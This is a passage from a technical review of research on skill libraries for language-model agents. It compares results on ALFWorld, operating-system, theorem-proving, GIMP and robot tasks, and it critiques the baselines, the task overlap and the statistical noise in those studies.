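| SkillForge, no removals | 132 | 91.4% |
| Skill-V | about 200 | 95.3% |
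| Skill1, no learned selection | 5,000 | 91.8% |
| Skill1, raw records | 5,000 | 92.4% |
| Skill1 | 5,000 | 97.5% |

The best result with the smaller model comes from a library of 21 skills, and the best with the larger model comes from a library of 5,000. Success varies by almost six points among the three versions of Skill1 with 5,000 entries. Some of the counts also reflect preset size limits. Skill1's library stopped at its limit of 5,000, and SkillForge's reached its own limit shortly before training ended.

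### What counts as one skill

Ma and colleagues point out that Skill-V needed less than 4% as many entries as Skill1, but they caution in a note to their results that the stored units may not be comparable. The units differ greatly across systems. Skill1's agent makes 16 attempts at each task and can store a skill from every success, so one task could add 16 nearly identical skills. At that rate, 313 tasks would fill the library. SkillMAS merges overlapping drafts, and one of its skills can cover most of a worker's job. SkillForge's initial 44 skills include 11 about common mistakes, such as finding an object and then leaving it behind.

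A larger library doesn't necessarily add more text to the agent's prompt, either. Skill1 gives the agent one skill per task from its library of 5,000, while Skill-V gives it up to eleven from about 200. To compare the systems fairly, a reader would need the total length of each library and the amount of skill text in a typical prompt.

Experiments within one system avoid most of these problems. Ma and colleagues changed only the skill library of their trained model, which solved 78.6% of the tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The final library contained revised skills as well as new ones, so this model's improvement can't be credited to the library's size. In a separate training run, a version that only added skills solved 68.8%, while one whose library never changed solved 73.4%.

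### TrackRL and the gap between agents with and without skills

Easy tasks can inflate a skill's value in SkillForge and Skill1, as in SkillMAS and MemRL. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withholding skills at random. Its system, TrackRL, makes eight attempts at each training task. In most of them, each selected skill has an even chance of being included in the prompt. If the agent succeeds in three of four attempts with a skill and one of four without it, the skill's estimated benefit on that task is 3/4 − 1/4, or 50 percentage points.

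One task gives a very noisy estimate, so TrackRL averages over many, with more weight on comparisons that have more attempts and a more even split. If n₊ attempts had the skill and n₋ did not, the weight is

n₊n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

which is 2 for an even split of eight attempts and 7/8 for a split of seven to one. TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only if its estimated benefit is more than two standard errors below zero. It retires a skill for planning whole tasks if the skill no longer helps and the model reliably succeeds without it.

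As evidence accumulated, most estimates of a skill's benefit moved close to zero. One skill that stayed in the library throughout training had an estimated benefit of 7 points after 310 comparisons. A library can therefore contain hundreds of skills, only a minority of which make a measurable difference.

Zhu and colleagues report results for Qwen3-4B on unseen ALFWorld tasks. When reinforcement learning began from the ordinary model, the agent solved 71.9% of the tasks with its skills and 64.1% without them. When the model first had supervised training on demonstrations, it solved 97.7% with skills and 95.3% without. Each score comes from 128 episodes, so these are differences of ten and three successes. The approximate 95% intervals for the differences, −4 to 19 points and −2 to 7 points, both include zero.

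They don't report the number of training seeds or how much results varied between training runs. The intervals therefore account only for random variation between test episodes, not between training runs.

The two tests of a checkpoint appear to have used different tasks, although Zhu and colleagues write that the tasks were the same. For the ordinary starting model, the task counts calculated from the scores for each task type include 14 heating tasks in the test with skills and 16 in the test without. The test with skills also included 31 Pick & Place tasks and 24 Pick Two & Place tasks, while ALFWorld's unseen split has 24 and 17, so the test either repeated some tasks or took some from elsewhere. The mix is much closer to that of the seen split, which has 35 and 24. A list of the task files would show whether these scores measure success in unfamiliar rooms.

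Supervised training made a much larger difference than the skill library. Starting from the supervised model raised the success of ordinary reinforcement learning without a library from 53.0% to 91.8% on unseen tasks. Which model writes the skills can matter just as much. In the same experiments, SkillRL solved 58.2% of tasks with skills written by GPT-5.6 Luna and 10.2% with skills written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

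The weaker TrackRL agent also had the larger library. TrackRL writes skills only after failures, so an agent that often fails produces many. The agent that started from the ordinary model had reached the limit of 300 skills in at least one of its two collections by step 67. The agent that started from the supervised model ended with 212 skills across both. TrackRL retired 33 whole-task planning skills in the run from the supervised model and 14 in the run from the ordinary model.

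## Whether stored skills are found and used

A skill in an agent's library can raise the success rate only if the agent receives it during a task, acts on it, and then succeeds where it would otherwise have failed. Each of these steps needs its own measurement:

| Step | What has to happen | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The skill is in the library | Count the active skills |
| Retrieved | The agent receives the skill's text or code during a task | Log every skill that reaches the agent |
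| Followed | The agent does what the skill prescribes | Compare the agent's actions with the instructions |
| Causes success | The agent succeeds because of the skill | Run the same tasks without the skill |

An agent might never open the skill that contains the lamp rule for ALFWorld's "examine" tasks, or it might open the skill and still type "examine" instead of using the lamp. It might also follow the rule and succeed, but have already known the rule without the skill. SkillMAS's method for crediting skills checks at most whether the agent opened the skill, followed it and succeeded, not whether it needed the skill.

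Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured retrieval and following separately, with 79 published skills and 177 tasks. Their agents at first see only a skill's name and a short description, and have to open the skill to read its procedure. Trigger is 1 if the agent opens the right skill and 0 if it doesn't. Compliance is the weighted share of the prescribed steps that the agent carries out, and Boundary is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respects. The overall score is

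SU = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

An agent that opens the skill, carries out 60% of the steps and obeys 70% of the prohibitions scores 0.63. An agent that never opens the skill scores 0, however good its work is. Han and colleagues also removed requirements that a strong model met without seeing the skill, which avoids the weakness of step matching in SkillMAS.

With Claude Code as the surrounding program, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs and then carried out about 63% of the prescribed steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in only 32% of runs, but then carried out 59% of the steps. The models differ almost entirely in how often they open the right skill.

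Han and colleagues paired 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without a library. Task completion was lower with the skill when the SU score was below about 0.5, and higher when the score was above that. They suggest that a half-followed procedure is worse than none because the agent commits to a tool or format and doesn't finish what it started. This is plausible, but a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason will also tend to have a low SU score. Pairing controls for differences in task difficulty, but not for chance failures in individual runs.

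### Two audits of mathematical libraries

Much of the doubt about skill libraries goes back to two audits of systems for mathematics. The first, *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024), examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, whose makers had reported higher accuracy and described their systems as building reusable libraries.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a language in which a computer checks every step. One part of the system, the prover, attempts a problem with retrieved lemmas (small proved statements) in its prompt. Another part, the evolver, proves lemmas that the prover has asked for and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the published logs of 495 successful attempts for lemmas that appeared in more than one solution:

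| Lemmas | Number |
|---|---|
| Learned | over 20,000 |
| In the prompt of a successful attempt | 1,233 |
| Name appears in two solutions | 6 |
| Full text appears in two solutions | 1 |

About 94% of the lemmas never appeared in the prompt of a successful attempt. Almost all of the others contributed to at most one solution, and no lemma appeared in three.

The logs cover only the prover's final attempts, so lemmas may still have helped inside the evolver or served as examples. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues proposed that LEGO-Prover's gains come instead from the system correcting its own mistakes. When a proof fails, its unproved lemmas go onto a list and the evolver tries them again, which can help with that problem without helping with others.

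They tested this by giving each problem its own store of lemmas. On 12 problems with 50 attempts each, this version solved one problem fewer than the ordinary system. But as they acknowledge, a library built from 12 problems has little to share, so this result is weak evidence about a library of 20,000 lemmas.

The evidence on TroVE is stronger. This system solves word problems by writing Python programs and stores helper functions in a library for later problems. For each problem, it writes 15 programs and takes the most common answer. Five programs don't use the library, five create a new helper function, and five use a stored one.

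Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 test questions. Its final libraries held 15 functions, and only two of these helped produce a correct solution on a later question. A function that tests for perfect squares helped once, and one that tests for primes helped twice. These three reuses can account for at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

They then removed the option of using stored functions but kept the total at 15 programs per problem. Over five trials, this version beat the full system on three of the four subjects, and the difference was statistically significant on two. On number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. Voting among many programs therefore seems to explain TroVE's gains better than reuse does. The fixed total matters because deleting the five library-based programs without replacing them would also have removed a third of the votes.

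### Lemmas used once and the cost of an attempt

The second audit, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and distinguished between using a lemma once and reusing it on another problem. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a retrieved lemma's name. No lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems. One lemma's name did appear in the proofs of two problems, but in a faulty step that the system's automatic repair then replaced.

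A lemma can also be useful as a pattern to adapt. To detect this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured the share of a lemma's words they would have to delete or replace to find it in the proof. A 20-word lemma with five words changed would score 0.25. Retrieved lemmas resembled the proofs more closely than lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved, so the prover did adapt some of them. But this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled the proofs of two different problems. For some problems, the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another problem, so the prover could not have reused any.

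They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model directly for a formal proof. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

| Model | Test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
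| GPT-4o | 20% sample | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% sample | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover led Draft-Sketch-Prove by about three problems out of 49 with GPT-4o and about two out of 24 with o3-mini. Both leads disappear with equal budgets. The equal-budget comparison in the last column could be unfair to a library that needs time to grow, since LEGO-Prover gets only nine attempts per problem with GPT-4o. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also let Draft-Sketch-Prove run until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove was still well ahead with GPT-4o-mini and about level with GPT-4o. They couldn't afford this test with o3-mini.

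This control has the same purpose as Pass@10 in the MemRL experiments, but it counts cost instead of attempts.

Neither audit shows that language models cannot reuse what they store. After reading the word problems, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the problems were too diverse for shared functions, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the problems had in common.

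### A GIMP agent that consults its library

Reuse is much easier to find in some systems from 2026. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) studies an agent that operates desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. In the image editor GIMP, the agent attempted the same 26 tasks in each of 35 rounds. Its prompt lists the names and descriptions of all its skills, and the agent can request the full text of any that look relevant. The skill library stayed empty for the first five rounds and held 27 skills at the end.

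The agent requested at least one skill in 82.4% of valid runs. If this figure includes the five rounds with an empty library, the agent consulted its library in nearly every run in which the library contained skills. Of all requests, 56.7% were for skills from the same task and 43.3% for skills from other tasks. The 43.3% is more interesting because the agent practised every task many times. It shows that the agent looked beyond its notes on the current task, but Hu and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the logs whether the agent followed those skills or benefited from them.

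An agent can retrieve relevant skills and still usually fail, as one GIMP task shows. The system created three skills from the task, which was to make an image's background transparent. It repeatedly edited the one that explains how to add a transparency channel, yet the agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds. The cause might lie outside the skill library. For instance, a separate model translates descriptions of buttons into screen positions, and better instructions won't help if it gets a position wrong.

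Hu and colleagues compared the agent with one whose library stayed empty throughout:

| Program | Difference in rounds 1–5, both libraries empty | Difference in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP | −4.0 points | +5.7 points |
| VLC | +4.7 points | +18.6 points |
| Writer | +9.1 points | +11.8 points |
| Thunderbird | −6.7 points | +12.4 points |

Once the skill-learning agent had skills, it did better than the other agent in all four programs. But the first column shows how much two runs can differ when neither agent has any skills, and in Writer most of the later lead was already present at that stage. Hu and colleagues ran each condition once and had no held-out tasks, so they showed gains only on tasks the agent had practised.

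### Robots that import a few skills often

In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models write robot-control programs in Python that can import skills saved on earlier tasks. An import is better evidence of use than a request for text, because it makes the skill's code part of the program. However, the program might still never call that code.

In the first half of RoboLab, the hardest group of simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5 built three separate libraries and imported 202 different skills 660 times in total. The most used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses, and the final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill files in a library. Some of the unused files were out of date, since newer versions had replaced 96 to 133 skills in each library.

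The popular skills were mostly general routines for gripping and moving. Twelve skills from a different simulator appeared in 52% of Opus's RoboLab programs. One of Opus's most reused skills grips a bowl by the rim. Opus wrote it because a bowl was wider than the gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. A library can thus be very useful even when four-fifths of its files go unused, which is also why some systems prune their libraries during training.

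Wang and colleagues also tested whether libraries caused success by running each model with and without one. On RoboLab, Kimi-k3 solved 30.1% of test episodes without a library and 51.9% with its own. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 46.9% without a library to 42.4% with its own, but reached 60.6% with Opus's library and 55.7% with Kimi-k3's. The model was the same each time, so these differences must come from the library's contents.

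A frequently used skill can also do a lot of damage. In one run, Opus wrote a routine to check whether an object had been placed correctly and calibrated it on only sixteen episodes. The routine reported success in 699 later episodes and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the robot stopped trying whenever the routine reported success, 637 episodes ended without another attempt to grasp the object. This run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The routine would still rank among the best in the library by how often it was retrieved and followed.

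### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. Hu and colleagues counted requests for skills, and Wang and colleagues counted imports. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in correct solutions to two different problems. LEGO-Prover would have looked much better on a count of retrieved lemmas, since the prompts for its 495 successful attempts contained 1,233 different lemmas.

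The tasks also differ in how much they overlap. Many robot tasks need the same grasp, and many GIMP tasks need the same menus, but competition problems have much less in common. The newer agents also have more control over what they retrieve. The GIMP agent chooses from a list and SEAR's models choose which code to import, while LEGO-Prover retrieves lemmas through an automatic search for similar text.

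A stronger model probably helps too, but strength alone isn't enough. In SEAR, the weaker DeepSeek-v4-flash imported library code in only 20% of its RoboLab programs. Inkling-small, which Wang and colleagues withdrew from the comparison, had saved 0, 6 and 2 skills in its three libraries after 47 tasks. But GPT-5.6-sol, which was second only to Opus on RoboLab without a library, imported skills from the other simulator only three times, compared with 86 times for Opus.

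None of these papers runs an old system on the new tasks or a new system on the old ones, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. Running SEAR's models on LEGO-Prover's problems, with a library they could search and import from, would be a good start.

### How large a library can get

A larger library is more likely to contain the right skill, but the agent may find that skill harder to pick out. Three experiments from 2026 varied library size and found that performance starts to fall at very different sizes.

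In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini saw a list of 5 to 200 one-line skill descriptions and had to name the right one for a task. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 and was about 20% at 200. Li fitted the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library and κ is the size at which accuracy has halved. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72, which gives an accuracy of about 90% with 20 skills, 72% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li describes this as a phase transition, but the curve slopes down smoothly and has no threshold at which selection suddenly fails.

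Similarity between skills was probably a bigger problem than library size. Li made the skills from 40 categories with five skills in each, so larger libraries contained more skills that were nearly alike. With all 200 skills, a model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20%, which is about what both models scored. In a separate test with 20 clearly distinct skills, both models were right every time. Replacing half of these with similar skills, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum", lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points at the same library size.

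Han and colleagues gave agents the right skill together with 0, 9, 19 or 29 others chosen at random. Performance dropped as the total rose from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. The agents rarely opened a wrong skill. In most failed runs, they opened none. In a separate test, Han and colleagues put the full text of the skill into the prompt from the start. The agents then recognised it as relevant more often but followed it no better.

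Ren, Kang and Zhang (2026), in *SKILLALIGN*, measured success on 140 ALFWorld tasks with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. In the main comparison, the agent received every skill in the library, either in full or in a compressed form that lists when to use the skill, what to do and what to watch out for. With 1,000 skills and MiniMax M2.7 as the backbone, the results were:

| What the agent received | Length in tokens | Success |
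|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0 | 50.7% |
| All skills, full text | 900,000 | 47.9% |
| All skills, compressed | 25,200 | 72.1% |
| Five most similar skills, full text | 4,700 | 73.6% |
| Five most similar skills, one-line hints | 80 | 75.0% |

The 24-point gap between full and compressed text is 34 tasks, far more than luck would explain. But Ren and colleagues note that the service running the model may have cut off or rejected a prompt of 900,000 tokens. In that case the agent may have seen few of the skills, which would explain why it did about as well as with none. Compressed skills also helped much less with a stronger model. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 89.3% of the tasks without skills and 93.6% with all 1,000 compressed skills, a difference of six tasks.

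With full text, success fell sharply as the library grew to 1,000 skills. With compressed text, it dipped at 500 skills, rose slightly at 1,000, and dropped again at 2,000. The dip at 500 could be noise, or the 1,000-skill library may have contained more skills useful for household tasks.

The three experiments disagree about where the decline begins mainly because they measured different things:

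| Experiment | Library sizes | What counted as success | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 1 to 30 | Opening the right skill, with the option of opening none | Between 1 and 10 |
| Li | 5 to 200 | Naming the right skill from a list | Beyond about 30 |
| Ren and colleagues, full text | 200 to 2,000 | Completing the task | By 1,000 |
| Ren and colleagues, compressed | 200 to 2,000 | Completing the task | Between 1,000 and 2,000 |

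Li's models had to name a skill, so they couldn't make the most common mistake in Han and colleagues' experiment, which was opening no skill. The ALFWorld agent didn't have to choose a skill, and it could complete half of the tasks without any. Several of its skills may also have contained the same useful advice, whereas Li accepted only one skill as correct. GPT-4o is also much older than the models in the other two experiments.

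The library sizes tested also limit what each experiment could detect. Han and colleagues tested no sizes between one skill and ten, so the decline they found could begin with the second skill. Ren and colleagues' smallest library had 200 skills, as many as Li's largest, so they would have missed any decline below that size.

If an agent receives only the five most similar skills, the size of the library matters mainly because it affects which five the search picks. If the library contains many near-duplicates, the search may return five versions of the same advice and leave out the skill the task needs.

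## Comparing household and operating-system results

The same ten-point gain can reflect very different amounts of learning on ALFWorld and on LifelongAgentBench's operating-system tasks, because the two differ in how much their tasks overlap, how well agents perform at the start, and how researchers set up their experiments.

Three more ALFWorld systems are useful for comparison. *EmbodiSkill* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the backbone fixed and used another model to revise a skill document after training tasks. *RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained the backbone by reinforcement learning while trying out new skills. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) involved no learning and compared ways of retrieving skills from a fixed library.

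On ALFWorld, the main experiments compare as follows:

| System | Backbone | Learned from | Version chosen on | Scored on | Known overlap | Compared with | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillMAS | mostly GPT-4o-mini | 70 tasks, repeatedly | the same 70 | 134 unseen | probably 70 tasks | seed system | one run |
| Traj-Bootstrap | GPT-4o-mini | about 3,500 training tasks | training tasks | 134 unseen | none | fixed human examples | five runs |
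| MemRL | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 3,553 training tasks | possibly the scored tasks | 140 seen | rooms | no memory | no spread given |
| EmbodiSkill | Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen2.5-14B | training tasks | not stated | 134 unseen | none | no skill, initial skill | no spread given |
| ReSkill | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B (trained) | training tasks | training tasks, for skills | seen and unseen | rooms, for seen tasks | training without skills | three replicates |
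| *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* | GPT-5.5 | 200 tasks | 140 other tasks | 134 tasks | none | starting skill | three learning runs |
| Graph-of-Skills | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two others | nothing | – | 140 tasks | – | all skills loaded | two runs |

On the operating-system tasks, the designs vary even more:

| System | Backbone | Learned from | Version chosen on | Scored on | Known overlap | Compared with | Repeats |
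|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillMAS | mostly GPT-4o-mini | 100 tasks, repeatedly | the same 100 | 150 tasks, and the next 100 | unclear for the 150 | plain model, on the 150 only | one run |
| MemRL | GPT-4o-mini | 350 tasks | possibly the scored tasks | 150 tasks | near-duplicates possible | no memory | no spread given |
| TokenWorth | Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | earlier tasks in the sequence | – | first attempts | none | no memory | one task order |
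| LifeSkill | Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | earlier tasks in the sequence | – | the sequence | retries may count | plain model | three task orders |

Nearly all of these experiments include an agent that hasn't learned, but comparing it with the trained agent isolates different things in different systems. In MemRL and EmbodiSkill, learning changes only the stored text, so the comparison also shows the effect of removing the library. SkillMAS also changes its workers, and ReSkill also changes the backbone's weights, so their gains can't be credited to stored skills alone.

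Only the GPT-5.5 experiment clearly used a separate selection set to choose its ALFWorld checkpoint. Experiments also rarely repeat the learning process. ReSkill's average on the seen split was identical across its three replicates with the 4B model, which suggests that He and colleagues tested one trained model three times instead of training three models.

### How far one rule reaches

Every ALFWorld task involves finding an object, so a better search method could help with all 134 unseen tasks. The agent that lost the statue, for example, used 20 of its 30 steps on drawers. If it had followed SkillMAS's advice to check open surfaces first and started with shelf 1, it would have seen the statue on the first step and picked it up on the second, leaving 28 steps to find the lamp.

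The same rule could help with a mug in a kitchen or a watch in a bedroom, unless the object is in a drawer. The lamp rule applies only to the 18 examine tasks, so it can add at most 13 points.

SkillMAS's skill for counting log lines is even narrower, since it helps only when a task asks for the total number of lines in several files. If five of the 500 operating-system tasks asked for this, the skill could raise the success rate by at most one percentage point, even if the agent would otherwise fail all five. The agent could count the lines correctly and still fail because it wrote the total to the wrong file.

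Suppose an operating-system task needs ten commands and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A skill that lets the agent always get one of the commands right raises this only to 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

Suppose an ALFWorld agent finds the object 70% of the time and gets each of three later steps right 95% of the time. Its chance of success is also 60%, but a skill that makes the search perfect raises it to 86%. The difference comes from one weak step that recurs in every task. The small Llama model probably had a similar weakness in the answer format for database tasks.

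Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the tasks within each benchmark are by comparing numerical encodings of their descriptions. The average similarity was 0.52 on ALFWorld, where MemRL's gain in the last round of practice was 17 points, and 0.39 on operating-system tasks, where the gain was 11 points. This fits the idea that more similar tasks offer more to reuse, but the two experiments used different backbone models.

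They also tested reuse more directly by restricting the agent to what it had learned from earlier attempts at the same task. The results are the share of tasks solved at least once in ten rounds:

| Tasks | Experience from the same task only | Experience from all tasks | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 93.0% | 98.1% | 5.1 points | 73% |
| Operating system | 71.4% | 80.4% | 9.0 points | 31% |

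Experience from other tasks helped on both benchmarks, so some of what an agent learns from one shell task is useful in others. The operating-system gain was larger in points, but the most an agent could gain on ALFWorld was seven points.

### Gains near the ceiling

The last column of that table shows how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved. If the success rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the share of failures removed is

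(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

In MemRL's held-out ALFWorld results, memory raised success by 14 points with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but it removed different shares of the failures. With GPT-4o-mini, the number of solved tasks rose from 44 to 64 of 140, which removed 21% of the failures. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 117 to 137, which removed 87%.

The better measure depends on the question. The gain in percentage points shows how many more chores get done. The share of failures removed better indicates how much of the remaining difficulty the agent has overcome, but it becomes very noisy near 100% success, where one lucky success can change it by a third.

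Zhang and colleagues chose different backbones for different benchmarks partly to avoid both this ceiling and models that succeed too rarely to provide useful feedback. This choice makes an effect of memory easier to detect, but it also means their main results for ALFWorld and operating-system tasks come from different models.

An agent that solves 98% of the 134 unseen tasks fails about three, and each task counts for about 0.75 percentage points. If a new version solved those three and still solved all the others, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. A significant result at the usual 5% threshold requires at least six newly solved tasks and no new failures, so once an agent solves more than 128 tasks, a single run can't show that another agent is better.

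The remaining failures may also be closely related. EmbodiSkill's best version failed nine unseen tasks, six of them heating tasks. If those six were set in the same kitchen or failed because of the same misunderstanding, one more rule could raise the agent's success rate from 93% to almost 98%. That would be useful, but weak evidence that the agent had become better at learning.

Agents have more room to improve on the operating-system tasks than on the household tasks, since MemRL still failed 38 of 150 held-out operating-system tasks. Some of that improvement may not be possible with a given backbone model, because GPT-4o-mini without memory failed 24% of the 500 tasks in all ten attempts.

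### How much the plain model's score varies

Gains also depend on how well the agent does before it learns, and researchers report very different starting points for the same model. These are the lowest and highest scores without stored experience:

| Tasks | Backbone | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 27.8% | 53.0% |
| Operating system | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 67.4% |
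| Operating system | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Operating system | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 44% |

Some of the variation in results comes from differences between the task sets. Another likely reason is that LifelongAgentBench comes with a program for running the agent, while researchers using ALFWorld usually write their own prompts and choose how many steps the agent gets and how much of the episode it can see.

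A weak baseline can make a learning method look more useful than it is. With GPT-4o-mini, MemRL reached 45.7% on held-out ALFWorld tasks after learning from the 3,553 training tasks. The same model had scored 53.0% with ReAct prompting and no learning, although that test used the unseen split. MemRL did improve on its own baseline, but a better prompt might have provided much of that gain with far less computation.

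The comparison between EmbodiSkill and GPT-5.2 has a similar problem. Ju and colleagues report that their agent, with Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone, outperformed GPT-5.2 by 31.58%, which is a relative difference. EmbodiSkill solved 125 of the 134 unseen tasks (93.28%) and GPT-5.2 solved 95 (70.89%), a lead of 22.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was tested without a skill, even though it had written the one that Qwen used. SkillMAS's seed system also solved more tasks than GPT-5.2, mostly using a much older and smaller model.

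It is more informative to compare EmbodiSkill with the same backbone at earlier stages. After a failed episode, the model that writes the skill decides whether the advice was wrong or the agent ignored good advice. If the advice was wrong, the system corrects it. If the agent ignored it, the rule stays as it is and the system adds a reminder to an appendix. Ju and colleagues compared this with a coarser method that revises the skill without making the distinction. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks, out of 134:

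| Backbone | Skill writer | No skill | Initial skill | Coarse revision | EmbodiSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.2 | 82 | 98 | 105 | 125 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3-flash | 82 | 107 | 115 | 117 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.2 | 62 | 88 | 95 | 116 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini-3-flash | 62 | 79 | 91 | 115 |

The initial skill increased the number of solved tasks by 16 to 26 before any revision, and learning added another 10 to 36. Separating bad advice from ignored advice helped a great deal in three of the four combinations and hardly at all in the fourth.

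The count of 125 tasks may be slightly too high. Ju and colleagues plotted the test score after each of ten revisions and write that the agent reached 93.28% "during evolution", so they may have reported the best of these scores. Given the noise Zeng and colleagues measured on ALFWorld, picking the best of ten equally good versions would add about four tasks, a small part of the 27 that this version gained over its initial skill.

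### Recent stronger models

Recent models can do well on ALFWorld without learning from its tasks, but their scores vary. Gemini-3-flash solved 82.1% of the unseen tasks in Ju and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues report 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the unseen split and 82.5% on the seen split. GPT-5.5 reached 87% with only its starting skill.

The highest of these recent scores comes from Graph-of-Skills, which links skills that depend on each other. For each task, it finds skills that match the description and then follows the links backwards to any other skills they need, returning at most eight. Liu and colleagues used 140 ALFWorld tasks, the size of the seen split, and averaged two runs:

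| Backbone | All skills loaded | Most similar skills | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 89.3% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 47.1% | 50.7% | 54.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes 12 more tasks when it uses the graph than when it loads every skill. The library never changed, so this gain comes entirely from better skill selection. Compared with ordinary similarity search, the graph adds six tasks with Claude and one with GPT-5.2 Codex. Liu and colleagues note that the ALFWorld skills lack the formal input and output descriptions that the system uses to find dependencies.

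The agents were not tested without skills, so the 97.9% doesn't show how much the library contributed. In the SKILLALIGN experiments, the five most similar skills raised MiniMax M2.7 from 50.7% to 73.6%, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, similarity search brought it only to 50.7%. Retrieving similar skills therefore helped the same model a lot or apparently not at all, depending on the library and the rest of the setup.

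The operating-system experiments mostly used smaller or older models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newer ones, reached 73.2% on first attempts with TokenWorth. A stronger model might also come close to the maximum score on these tasks.

### One method on two benchmarks

SkillMAS and MemRL both improved on household and operating-system tasks. This is evidence that their learning methods work in more than one setting, but it doesn't show that anything learned in one setting helped in the other.

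Pan and colleagues ran SkillMAS separately on each benchmark, with different seed skills. On the operating-system tasks, the rules for adding workers refer to file systems, user and group policies, and text and log checks instead of household steps. So although the method is general, people who knew the tasks still had to do some preparation.

MemRL's update rule was the same on both benchmarks, but it built a separate memory for each. Zhang and colleagues did try combining memories from two parts of LifelongAgentBench. They merged the operating-system and database memories and ran the agent again, without further learning:

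| Tasks | Own memory | Merged memory |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Database | 96.0% | 96.0% |

The merged memory did almost no harm but brought no benefit. Zhang and colleagues explain that the similarity filter keeps database memories out of shell tasks and shell memories out of database tasks. The filter therefore prevents interference by blocking nearly all exchange between the two. They did not include ALFWorld in this experiment.

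ReSkill tests the move to a new domain more directly. During training, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, some with its current skills and some with a proposed new version. The system shifts later attempts towards the version that succeeds more often, and after five training steps it keeps the better one. With Qwen3-4B, ReSkill solved 89.8% of ALFWorld tasks across both splits, compared with 62.7% for a version that accepted every proposal without this testing and 75.3% for reinforcement learning without skills.

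He and colleagues then froze the weights of the model trained on ALFWorld and moved it to ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks that is also text-based. ReSkill continued to propose, test and accept skills there. In their plot, it improves quickly while the baselines stay near zero. They conclude that training had given the model a general ability to follow and benefit from new skills.

This is evidence that something in the weights carried over, but the skills that helped on ScienceWorld came from experience on ScienceWorld. To show that ALFWorld training made the difference, He and colleagues would need to run the same procedure with the original Qwen model. They could also test the ALFWorld skills on ScienceWorld before the system adds any new ones. The 48.8% they report on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks comes from a separate experiment and doesn't measure transfer from ALFWorld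 to ScienceWorld.

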